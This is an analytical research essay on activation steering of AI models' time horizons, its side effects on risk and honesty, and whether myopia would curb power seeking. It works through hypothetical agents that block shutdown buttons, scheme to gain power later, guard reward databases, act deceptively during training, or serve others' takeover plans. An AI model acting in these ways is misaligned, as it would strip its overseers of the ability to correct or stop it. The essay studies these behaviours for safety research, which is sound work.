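With c and d both positive, the score improves for strengths between 0 and c/d, and gets worse at higher strengths and at every negative one. Mráz and Shenk found that pattern, though many other curves would fit it too. On such a task, steering towards the short term does more harm than steering equally far towards the long term, because the model loses the useful effect and the noise still lowers its score. The sign of c can differ between tasks. In Llama 2, the small changes in MMLU scores went the other way, with a gain from steering towards the short term.

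### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies confirm that side effects usually grow with the intended effect, but their size varies widely. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 11 models along directions for moral values and tested each on 2,000 MMLU questions. Within the main range of steering strengths, accuracy never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points.

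By contrast, one method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points when it steered towards honesty, but did little harm when it steered towards compassion. The method steers tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary, and in this model ordinary neutral text fell on the dishonest side, so the method steered text that needed no correction. A fixed horizon vector has no such boundary, so it steers an invoice total as strongly as a decision about next year's stock.

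*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. The researchers measured how clearly the answers expressed a chosen concept, and combined eleven side effects, such as losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety, into one score. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without causing more side effects.

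The table gives some of the results for the model with 2 billion parameters. Each measure runs from 0 to 2, and each cell gives the change for English prompts, then the average change for prompts in four other languages. The A-PSR method learns its vector by training and adjusts the vector's strength for each token.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
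| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The difference of means, the method behind the horizon vectors, gained a third as much as the prompt and lost far more fluency. In other languages its gain stayed the same while its losses more than doubled, so a test on familiar prompts could badly underestimate them. The comparison may be unfair to the method, since Yang and colleagues steered every concept at layer 20, and the horizon studies found large differences between layers. The comparison also didn't include vectors for time.

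Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't meant to affect, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. A vector that carries something useful besides its intended concept would produce this pattern. The finding makes the gain on TravelPlanner more believable, but it is also another reason to doubt that the gain came from a longer horizon.

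*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested whether the similarity between two steering vectors predicts how steering one behaviour affects the other. Across 67 behaviours in three models, similarity explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in these effects. The effects were also often asymmetric, so that steering behaviour A could strengthen B while steering B weakened A. An operator therefore could not infer how a horizon vector affects a model's honesty from how an honesty vector affects its patience.

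## Effects on honesty and risk-taking

None of the three horizon studies measured honesty or risk-taking in a steered model. Mráz and Shenk list loss of factual accuracy as one way steering could become unsafe, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave risk to future work. Gupta and Shenk studied how models represent time, not what steered models write. The closest attempt is Cook and colleagues' simulated job search, in which vectors for patience and for risk tolerance both had inconsistent effects. Studies that steered other traits offer some indirect evidence about what a horizon vector would do.

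### Why patience and risk look alike

Someone who refuses to wait for a reward may care less about later rewards, or may doubt that this one will arrive. Suppose that at each step a promised reward r disappears for good with probability h. The chance that it survives t steps is (1 − h)^t, so its expected value is

(1 − h)^t · r

This is the exponential discounting formula with 1 − h in place of γ. In the earlier example, the shop could sell its coats for £1,000 today or £1,500 in six months. An agent with γ = 0.90 per month and no doubts about the later sale values it at about £797, so it sells now. An agent that doesn't discount, but thinks the later sale has a 10 per cent chance of falling through each month, also values it at about £797 and sells now. If an agent both discounts and has doubts, the weight is [γ(1 − h)]^t, and an observer can infer only the product γ(1 − h) from its choices.

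Risk aversion can have the same effect. Suppose the agent doesn't discount, puts the monthly risk at only 5 per cent, and values money by its square root, so that each extra pound matters less than the one before. The later sale has an expected value of £1,103, but this agent values it the same as a certain £811, so the agent also sells now.

Doubt can even produce the hyperbolic curve. If the risk per day is a known rate λ, the chance that a reward survives a delay D is e^(−λD). An agent that doesn't know λ has to average over the possible values. If it treats λ as exponentially distributed with mean k, the average is

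∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λD) dλ = 1 / (1 + kD)

which is the hyperbolic formula. On this reading, the human controls' k of 0.013 would mean that they expected an average risk of 1.3 per cent a day, with no preference for earlier rewards at all.

In Mráz and Shenk's money questions, the user has "an offer" and the prompt doesn't guarantee payment, so the model could doubt that the money will arrive. Steered most strongly towards the short term, Qwen3-32B recommended 100 dollars now over 10,000 in ten years. A model with no time preference would do this if it thought the offer had at least a 37 per cent chance of disappearing each year. Steered towards the long term, the model treated 100 dollars now as equal to about 180 in ten years, which implies a yearly risk of about 6 per cent. The vector may therefore have changed how much the model trusted the offer.

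Guaranteeing both payments in the prompt might not remove every reason to prefer the earlier one. When Qwen3-4B chose $31 now over $85 in a week, its reasoning treated both payments as guaranteed but still mentioned inflation and missed opportunities.

### Steering a model's attitude to risk

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built three vectors for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The simplest was the difference between the model's average activations for words such as "gamble" and "peril" and for words such as "stability" and "shelter".

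The other two procedures started from the model's own judgements. In one, the researchers offered the model two gambles, each with some chance of paying 0, 50 or 100 dollars. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, and repeated this for 3,000 choices. Gambles the model preferred were kept longer, so the record of its choices showed its preferences. In the second, they asked the model how much it would pay to play each gamble. The researchers then recorded activations while the model judged how appealing each gamble was, and fitted a regression that predicted the preferences from the activations. They used the regression's weights as the steering vector.

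The researchers tested the vectors on four choices that involved no delay. In one, the model chose between an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000 dollars and a certain gain of 3,000. In another, it chose between a 5 per cent chance of gaining 100 dollars and a certain gain of 5. The other two turned the same sums into losses. Adding either of the two vectors built from the model's judgements moved the model towards the gamble, and subtracting either moved it away, at strengths of up to 900. The vector built from words had little effect. The researchers used the same four choices to pick the best layer for each vector, so the reported effects are probably somewhat too large.

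In another test, the model rated how risky 150 real activities were, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses. Zhu and colleagues write that the two judgement-based vectors consistently outperformed the word vector, but their statistics show that with negative steering, the word vector changed the ratings more than the vector based on willingness to pay did.

The vectors also affected the model's moral language. When steered towards risk with the vector from the 3,000 choices, the model called stealing a cable television connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. When steered away from risk, it wrote only that this was "not ethical". A risk vector may therefore change how seriously a model treats wrongdoing, but these are selected examples, and the model still called cheating on an exam a very bad idea under the same steering towards risk.

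### What a model says about risk and what it does

The poor result for the word vector fits a broader comparison by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026). In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, they built risk vectors in nine ways and tested them in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon to keep collecting rewards, but may lose them. Two questionnaires measured how the models described themselves. The researchers counted an effect only if it was well outside the range produced by random vectors.

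| Source of the vector | Tests in which behaviour changed | Tests in which self-description changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak, inconsistent effects |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

The vectors made from choices were also narrow, keeping only 7 per cent of their effect in the other game. The vectors made from instructions seemed to change both behaviour and self-description, but much of their effect on behaviour came from superficial cues. Removing twelve directions for features such as task wording, quantities and response format left only 32 per cent of that effect. Most of the loss came from removing cues about quantity, such as "Flip as many cards as possible".

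Researchers derive horizon vectors from written answers they supply, so the vectors are closer to descriptions than to a record of the model's choices. The vectors also change the model's recommendations about money, so they can affect more than how it describes itself. But recommending something to a user is different from taking a risk in pursuit of a goal. A test of risk-taking should therefore have the model make choices rather than answer a questionnaire about its attitude to risk.

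Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-description, and reversed the sign of the second. Behaviour and self-description then moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk. A steered model's account of its own patience could be wrong in the same way, which makes Mráz and Shenk's concern about a hidden horizon more plausible.

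### Do risk and patience vectors overlap?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe risk and time preferences in language models as entangled, citing Zhu and colleagues among others. But the tests by Zhu and colleagues involved no delays, so they can't show whether a risk vector also changes patience. The horizon studies didn't include a risk vector.

Measuring the angle between one risk vector and one horizon vector wouldn't settle the question either. Zhu and colleagues fitted two vectors for the same trait to the same activations, and the correlation between them was −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. A horizon vector could therefore seem to align with risk-seeking or oppose it, depending on the layer and the method used to measure risk.

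Tak and colleagues tested how emotions affect choices about risk and choices about time. Without steering, Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode chose between gambles and certain sums almost exactly by expected value. A fear vector made it more cautious, and the effect grew smoothly with the vector's strength, whereas instructions to feel fear stopped it gambling almost entirely. However, the unsteered model already needed a smaller premium for longer delays, so its choices about time are a poor basis for judging whether fear changed risk-taking and patience together.

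These results suggest one way a horizon vector could affect risk-taking. Steering towards the short term can make advice sound like a response to an emergency, and if that urgency resembles fear, the model might avoid gambles. But Llama 2's myopic answers sounded excited, and Tak and colleagues found that instructions to feel anger led Qwen3-4B to gamble even when the gamble was worth less than the guaranteed sum. Even the direction of the side effect is therefore hard to predict.

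Some tests that appear to measure risk aversion may also measure patience. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) steered risk aversion using features learned from a model's activations, and had the model choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and US Treasury bonds. Steering changed the choice more gradually than prompting did, and prompting also activated unrelated concepts. But the best choice between shares and bonds depends partly on how long an investor can wait, so a vector that changed only patience could also change the model's choice.

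### The error-monitoring direction

One result from the horizon studies has some bearing on honesty. Rios-Sialer and colleagues built 1,250 chains of mathematical reasoning with two to four steps. Some were correct, and others had an error in the first or second step, such as a wrong operator or unit. Probes on the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 detected whether a chain already contained an error with 93 to 95 per cent accuracy in layers 19 to 31, which also contain much of the information about time. Probes for detecting whether the current step was the faulty one reached only 73.8 per cent.

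The researchers then compared the error probe with a probe for short-term and long-term answers. At the six layers they report, the cosine similarity was between −0.05 and 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. They infer that steering along the time direction should not disturb the model's sensitivity to errors, and that a second vector could increase error awareness at the same time, but they did not steer the model to test this.

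A cosine near zero is weak evidence for this, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. The comparison used a space reduced to 50 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.14.

The time probe also partly worked on the error task. Although it was trained only on short-term and long-term answers, it separated faulty reasoning from correct reasoning with 73 per cent accuracy at layer 10 and 57 to 65 per cent at the reported layers from 19 to 25. Activations during faulty reasoning must therefore tend to lie further towards one end of the time direction. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this to a curved region that the two variables share, but a simpler explanation would also fit the result.

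Suppose that activations have two entries, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The time probe points along (1, 0) and the error probe along (0, 1), so their cosine is zero. As explained earlier, the best linear classifier points along Σ⁻¹d, so each difference of means d must be proportional to Σ times the probe's direction:

| | Probe direction | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
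| Time | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| Error | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) |

Faulty steps are on average 0.8 further along the time probe than correct ones, so with a well-placed threshold the time probe would classify about 66 per cent of steps correctly as faulty or correct. More importantly, steering usually adds the difference of means, not the probe's direction. The difference of means for time has a cosine of 0.62 with the error probe, so adding it would also change how strongly the activations indicate an error, even if the time and error probes are perpendicular.

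It isn't known whether the real activations have this structure. Researchers could check by comparing the steering vector with the error probe before any steering. The opposite transfer, from errors to time, doesn't help much to answer this. The error probe scored exactly 50 per cent on the time task at five of the six layers, but it may have put every answer in the same class because its threshold came from mathematical text.

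Even if steering left the error signal intact, the model might not remain honest. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that this signal barely affected the model's confidence in its output, so a model can present a result as correct even when the signal indicates that its reasoning has gone wrong.

### Unintended changes in other steering studies

Perpendicular vectors can still affect the same behaviour. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites a result in which vectors for doubtful or scrutinising personas achieved 68 to 98 per cent of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built vector did, although they pointed in largely independent directions.

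*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found detectable side effects in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs of behaviours it tested. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale. Random vectors changed it by about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular steering directions rather than from disturbing the model in general.

About 64 per cent of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, in which models became either more elaborate and explanatory or more terse. A horizon vector could plausibly have this side effect, since long-term answers tend to be more systemic than short-term ones. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness also made the model disclose more uncertainty. If a horizon vector partly encodes thoroughness, subtracting it might make a model less likely to disclose uncertainty.

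*SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of such side effects, found that they vary between models. Steering against hallucination usually changed little else. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, steering against one type of hallucination caused large changes in implicit bias and political views, and the political shifts could go in opposite directions in different models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 per cent throughout, so a stable reasoning score is weak evidence that other behaviour is unchanged. Steering towards harmless traits can also weaken refusals of harmful requests, even when the steering vector is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

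Researchers can partly predict side effects before steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses ordinary, unsteered text to learn a matrix W that predicts later activations from earlier ones, and a probe r for each behaviour. The predicted effect of a vector v is

⟨Wv, r⟩

The method accounts for how the intervening layers change a steering vector's effect, which a cosine between two steering vectors does not. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. For a horizon vector, it could suggest which behaviours to test first, but it couldn't show that the vector was safe.

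### How to test a horizon vector

Qwen3-32B would be a good model to start with because Mráz and Shenk have already measured how much their vector changes its choices. The side-effect tests should use the same strengths, from −128 to 128, and at least layers 32 and 44, where the vector had its largest effects on money and on written choices. Weaker settings could miss side effects that appear when the vector is strong enough to be useful.

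Researchers should also add several random vectors of the same length at each setting. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight per model, which gives a range for the effect of disturbance alone. One random vector per layer isn't enough, since a single one changed the price of waiting in Qwen3-32B by a factor of about 2.6.

The gambles should pay out immediately and have stated probabilities. For example, the model could choose between a certain 3,000 dollars today and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 dollars today. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse, but that changing an option's position in the list could change the value a model assigned to it. Each gamble should therefore appear in both orders. Some should also include an option that is worse in every respect, to detect whether a steered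 model has stopped comparing the options properly.

The questions about delay should state that both payments are guaranteed and protected against inflation. Because a model may doubt the guarantee anyway, researchers should separately ask how likely each payment is to arrive. Together with the gambles, these questions would help explain the earlier results on offers of money:

| Immediate gambles | Guaranteed delayed payments | Most likely explanation |
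|---|---|---|
| No change | Change | The vector changes time preference |
| Change | No change | The vector changes the model's attitude to risk |
| Change | Change | The vector changes both, or a broader trait such as caution |
| No change | No change | The vector changes something else, such as trust that an ordinary offer will be honoured |

If both kinds of choice change, the next step is to remove the risk component from the horizon vector v, as the test proposed earlier does with the urgency component. This gives v′ = v − ⟨v, r⟩ r, where r is a risk vector of length one, built from the model's own choices between immediate gambles. Researchers should first confirm that r changes the model's choices on new gambles, since removing an ineffective vector would be uninformative. If v and r have a cosine of 0.3, v′ is still 95 per cent as long as v, so its shorter length could not explain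 a large loss of effect. Removing a random direction instead would be a further control.

If v′ still changes choices about delay but no longer affects gambles, the two effects are separable and v′ is the better vector to use. If both effects disappear, the model probably uses much the same direction for risk and patience. If v′ still changes the gambles, r may have captured only part of how the model handles risk, or later layers may recreate what was removed. Kocielnik and colleagues found signs that later layers do this. Removing related directions from their behavioural vectors left about 92 per cent of the effect, but removing them from the activations at every layer left only 40 to 61 per cent. Removal at every layer can also damage the unsteered model's answers, so it needs its own baseline.

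A test of honesty must distinguish dishonesty from lost knowledge, since both can produce wrong answers. The model should write an answer to each factual question twice, first when the question is asked neutrally and then after the user has confidently stated a wrong answer. The test should also include questions with no known answer, to check whether the model admits this. If accuracy on the neutral questions falls by a similar amount with the horizon vector and the random vectors, steering has probably damaged the model's general capability. If the model still answers the neutral questions correctly but agrees with the user's false claims more often, steering has made it more sycophantic. If it invents answers to the unanswerable questions more often, steering has made it less likely to admit ignorance.

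Finding no change is informative only if the test is large enough. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 80 per cent, the difference between two independent samples has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Asking the same questions with and without the vector would usually reduce this margin. Researchers should also report results for positive and negative strengths separately, since an operator shortening an agent's horizon would use only negative ones.

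## Whether a shorter horizon would restrain power seeking

Shortening an agent's horizon might restrain power seeking because gaining power usually means giving something up now for a later benefit, and an agent that gives later outcomes little weight has little reason to do that. Carlsmith (2023) gives an example in *Scheming AIs*. Suppose that no AI system will be able to take over from humans, or seize control of its own rewards, for at least six months. A model whose only goal is reward within a shorter training episode gains nothing by helping to prepare a takeover, and might even expose other models' preparations if that earned it reward now. A schemer, Carlsmith's term for a model that behaves well in training to gain power later, has reason to start preparing at once.

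A badly behaved model should also be easier to catch if its horizon is short. Carlsmith describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model reward for behaving badly. A model that wants only reward in the current episode should take the offer if it believes it, while a schemer may decline and wait for a better opportunity.

### When power is worth its cost

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step. It could instead spend 10 steps earning nothing while it gains power, and then earn 3 per step for ever. Under exponential discounting, the two plans are worth

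carry on: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

gain power: 3γ^10/(1 − γ)

The agent invests only if γ^10 exceeds 1/3, so only if γ is above about 0.896. At that value, a reward loses half its weight every 6.3 steps. If gaining power takes n steps and multiplies earnings by R, the condition is

γ > R^(−1/n)

The table gives the lowest discount factor at which the agent invests.

| Steps needed to gain power | Earnings multiplied by 3 | Earnings multiplied by 100 |
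|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.896 | 0.631 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.010 |

An agent with γ = 0.7 would turn down ten lean steps if they led to triple earnings, but would accept them for a hundredfold increase. For any γ above 0, a large enough gain would outweigh the delay.

A cut-off gives firmer protection. If an agent counts the next H steps equally and ignores everything after them, carrying on is worth H and gaining power is worth R(H − n), so it invests only if

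H > nR/(R − 1)

With n = 10 and R = 3, the horizon must be longer than 15 steps. As R grows, this threshold falls towards 10 but never below it, so an agent that looks ahead 10 steps or fewer won't make this investment however large R is.

Hyperbolic discounting gives almost no protection of this kind. The weight 1/(1 + kD) shrinks so slowly that its sum over endless steps is infinite, so a permanent gain always outweighs ten steps of lower reward. Even with k = 1 per step, which halves the value of a reward one step away, the agent prefers to invest if it expects to run for at least 45 steps in total.

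The same agent might never start, though. By waiting one step, it gains 1 now and loses 3 at step 10, a loss it currently values at 3/11. It therefore prefers to start at the next step, but when that step comes, it prefers to wait again. With these numbers, this happens whenever k is above 0.2. Such an agent would keep putting off an opportunity that stays open but might seize one that was about to close. Researchers don't know which discount curve describes language models, so they can't infer from how a model discounts money how it would respond to a chance to gain power.

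### Power that costs nothing

The calculation assumes that the agent has to give something up. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied a broader set of cases, including some in which it doesn't. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can achieve from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front puts the result on a per-step scale. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead move to either of two states and stay there permanently, its starting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

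In Turner and colleagues' main example, the agent reaches a fork where one branch offers copies of all the options in the other, plus some more. They proved that the larger branch is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the smaller one at every discount factor γ from 0 to 1, and for more when γ is strictly between 0 and 1. Even a very impatient agent therefore has some reason to keep its options open when it gives up nothing by doing so. At γ = 0, if rewards follow the same distribution in every state, the agent is equally likely to take either branch, because it considers only the next state.

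For small γ the tendency should be weak, since the immediate rewards on the two branches will rarely be equal and the difference will usually settle the choice. But this means that impatience works mainly against power the agent must give up immediate reward to get. If a shop owner gives an agent more access to the bank account than it needs, the agent doesn't have to be patient to keep it.

The results about shutdown depend more on patience. Turner and colleagues proved that agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state they can't leave, while staying on gives them many places to end up. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. This gives some support to the idea that a shorter horizon would help. However, the theorems cover only optimal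 behaviour in finite environments, and "tend" refers to a count of possible reward functions, most of which no developer would choose.

A shorter horizon might also change which kind of power an agent seeks. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), notes that whether an action counts as seeking power depends on the discount factor, and that more short-sighted agents might accumulate short-term power. For example, an agent running a shop might empty the reserve account this afternoon instead of spending several months making its suppliers dependent on it.

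### Patience and the off switch

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) examines one form of power, an agent's control over its own shutdown. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Under conditions such as consistent preferences between all outcomes, Thornley proved that a more patient agent will sacrifice more to manipulate the button.

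His example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts in the next step to finding 50 now. Suppose its owner is about to shut it down. It can find 50 facts now and be shut down, or spend this step blocking the shutdown button and find 101 facts in the next. These are the same two amounts at the same two times, so the agent blocks the button. With exponential discounting, it prefers the 101 facts in both cases if γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495.

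A less patient agent still resists shutdown when resisting is cheap. With γ = 0.3, the agent wouldn't give up 50 facts to save the 101, but it would give up 30. An agent that earns 1 per step indefinitely would pay up to γ/(1 − γ) to prevent a shutdown at the next step:

| Discount factor γ | Most the agent would pay now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.5 reduces the most the agent would sacrifice to block the button by a factor of 99. This is a large improvement if blocking the button is difficult, but it makes little difference if the agent can do it with one short command. Thornley considers impatience promising for this reason, but says it works only if people can ensure that manipulating the button requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

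Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that existing arguments about shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they support fears of an existential catastrophe. He also argues that some technical solutions reduce performance too much. His first objection is about how much danger follows from theorems like Thornley's, so even if he is right, a more patient agent still has more to lose from a shutdown.

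### Fast gains and uncertain horizons

Agents that work on computers can sometimes gain power in a few steps, for example by copying a password or giving themselves administrator rights, so even steep discounting may not stop them. Carlsmith points out that even a modest goal, such as solving a mathematics problem correctly, could lead a model to take large amounts of computing power to check its answer repeatedly.

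He still expects agents with limited goals to behave less destructively. An agent told to make three to five paperclips by 5 pm can get more than 99 per cent of what it wants without taking over anything. But a deadline doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If the agent locked everyone else out of a system to finish its work by 5 pm, they would still be locked out at 6 pm, even though the agent doesn't care what happens then.

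A model's horizon may also depend on what it thinks its episode is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on models that pursue reward or similar goals, calls this a key question for the risk of a takeover. If developers reward a model after it finishes one small piece of work, it probably has too little time to disempower anyone. If it treats its entire deployment as one episode, taking over becomes a much more plausible way to earn reward. Carlsmith describes a more extreme case, a model that wants the number recording its reward never to be edited. Even though its task might last only an hour, it would have a reason to guard the database holding that number indefinitely.

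The safest case in the essay is a model that chooses each action only for that action's own reward. A single action is almost certainly not enough for a takeover. Several actions could still work together if the later ones, after gaining control of the rewards, rewarded the earlier ones. In theory, a model choosing a later action only for that action's reward wouldn't do this. But rewarding the earlier actions would require almost no sacrifice, so even a slight tendency to do it might be enough. The essay therefore treats the difficulty of cooperation as only weak reassurance.

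A model with a short horizon could also serve someone else's long-term plan. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research warns that many fitness-seeking models would take little to satisfy, so other misaligned AIs, or people trying to take power, could easily recruit them. For example, a shop agent optimized only for today's takings might hand over the supplier database to anyone who placed a large enough order before closing time.

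### The same limit on useful work

The threshold calculation applies equally to investments other than power. Suppose a programming agent could spend 10 steps writing tests, which earn nothing by themselves, and then finish three times as much working code per step. The threshold is again 0.896, so an agent impatient enough to refuse the investment in power would also skip the tests.

A discount factor can separate useful investments from power seeking only if the investments pay off faster or better than power does. If the tests take 2 steps and power takes 10, and each triples earnings, then for any γ between 0.577 and 0.896 the tests are worth running and power is not worth seeking. This range shrinks as power becomes more valuable. If power multiplies earnings by 100, the upper limit falls to 0.631, and if it multiplies them by more than 243, no discount factor works.

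A cut-off has a similar drawback. A 10-step horizon rules out dangerous plans that take more than 10 steps, but it also makes the agent useless for projects that need more than 10. Thornley argues more generally that less patient agents tend to be less useful.

This gives developers a commercial reason to train for longer horizons. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith notes that developers who want models to do long tasks may well train them on very long episodes. In an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he lists myopic agents among the tools that may be useful, at least for a while, because they could help researchers find better methods. Carlsmith also argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the training episode, even if developers didn't ask for them. He argues this applies whether the episodes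 are long, or short but designed to encourage long-term planning.

### Ngo's objections to myopic training

One possible way round this trade-off is to have a supervisor consider the long term while the agent seeks only approval for its next action. Researchers call this myopic training, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops a version that combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had earlier raised several objections to the general idea, and Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *MONA*, answered them.

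Ngo argued that myopic training makes agents less competitive, because the supervisor has to predict the consequences of every action. If an agent sends an email, for example, a supervisor in ordinary training can wait for the reply and reward the agent if it went well, but in myopic training the supervisor has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. Shah replied that someone always has to predict long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback, and that it is safer for people to do this than for an agent they don't yet trust.

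Ngo also argued that approval isn't inherently safer than reward. If M(s, a) is the supervisor's approval of action a in state s, the same behaviour is optimal under the reward

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. A supervisor who approves whatever should lead to the most berries therefore gives the agent the same reasons to gain power as a reward for berries would. Shah answered that a human supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world to collect berries would disapprove, whereas an automatic count of berries would go on rewarding it. He concluded that small mistakes in approval are less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small mistakes in a reward function.

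This reply depends on the supervisor recognising the plan. Ngo pointed out that if supervisors look at a whole sequence of actions before judging it, they will approve every step of a successful attempt to mislead them. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) adapts one of his examples, in which an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The supervisor can't judge the novel's effects without reading it, and reading it may persuade them.

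Much of the disagreement is about whether people can judge actions without estimating how good the results will be. Shah thought they often could, especially if the supervisor, perhaps helped by other AI systems, was more capable than the agent. Ngo thought that for difficult tasks they would end up predicting results, which would bring back the incentives they were trying to avoid. Ngo's position seems stronger for work like running a company, where few steps are good or bad in themselves. Shah's seems stronger for actions that a person would recognise at once as dangerous.

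They agreed that myopic training needn't produce a myopic agent, which is the point that matters most for power seeking. Training that scores only the current action doesn't reward an agent for caring about next year, but it may not remove that concern.

### Acting for the future without patience

Xu and Hubinger describe how even an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 could act as if it cared about the future. In their example, pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1 now but takes away 10 in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. Refusing resembles deception during training, because in both cases the agent gives up reward now to get more later.

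Suppose the agent believes that its earlier versions reason exactly as it does. If it presses, they probably pressed too, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9. If it refuses, they probably refused too, so it expects 0. It therefore expects to do 9 better by refusing, even though it cares only about the present episode. This reasoning could apply to language models, because many copies of the same model often run at once or one after another. It is less clear that training would produce an agent that treats its copies' choices as evidence.

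Uncertainty can have a similar effect. If pressing the button instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that doesn't know which step it is at should refuse if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past step 1,000. A model that can't tell training from deployment might likewise behave well in case it is being tested.

A myopic agent can also have the wrong goal. An agent whose immediate goal is to avoid pressing the button will never press it. Xu and Hubinger note that every sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic isn't enough to show that it is safe. They expect the more worrying myopic goals to be unlikely in practice because such goals are more complicated than most goals that training could produce.

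Language models can also pick up long-term behaviour in a more ordinary way, by imitation. They learn from text by people who save for retirement, found companies and plot coups. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) lists six ways a short-sighted system could come to act for the long term, including by simulating far-sighted people or agents and adopting their concerns. Such a model might choose 10 dollars today over 100 next month when asked, but still work towards a distant goal when playing a character who has one. That long-term behaviour wouldn't come from multiplying rewards by γ, so a low measured γ would be little help in predicting it.

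Real models may also have a mix of short-term and long-term motives. Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that a small long-term motive could matter a great deal when acting on it sacrifices little in the short term. For example, if an agent gives 99 per cent of its weight to today's results and 1 per cent to power next year, it will choose whichever option brings more power next year whenever its options give equal results today. The essay also suggests that long-term motives may prevail as a model reflects on its goals, because a goal such as maximising current reward gives the model little reason to preserve that goal.

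Under some discount functions, an agent's horizon lengthens over time even though its goal stays the same. One example is *power discounting*, in which the weight of a reward at step t is t^(−β). With β = 1.01, an agent gives a reward ten steps away about 9 per cent of the weight of an immediate one at step 1, and about 91 per cent at step 100. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a simulated agent with this discount function took small immediate rewards for about the first 100 steps, so a test during that period would have classified it as myopic. It then began to collect larger delayed rewards, and eventually collected only those.

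### Harm that comes later

A short-sighted agent has less reason to plan a harmful act that pays off next year, but it also has less reason to avoid an act whose harm comes next year. With γ = 0.5 per month, a loss of £1,000 in twelve months counts as 24 pence today. The shop agent will therefore skip a fire-safety check that would prevent that loss if skipping it saves £1 now, even if discounting is the only reason it undervalues the shop's future losses.

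The button example has the same problem. Xu and Hubinger want an agent that reliably presses the button, because pressing it would show that the agent doesn't trade present reward for future reward. But if the loss of 10 fell on the owner, pressing the button would be the kind of recklessness the owner wants to avoid.

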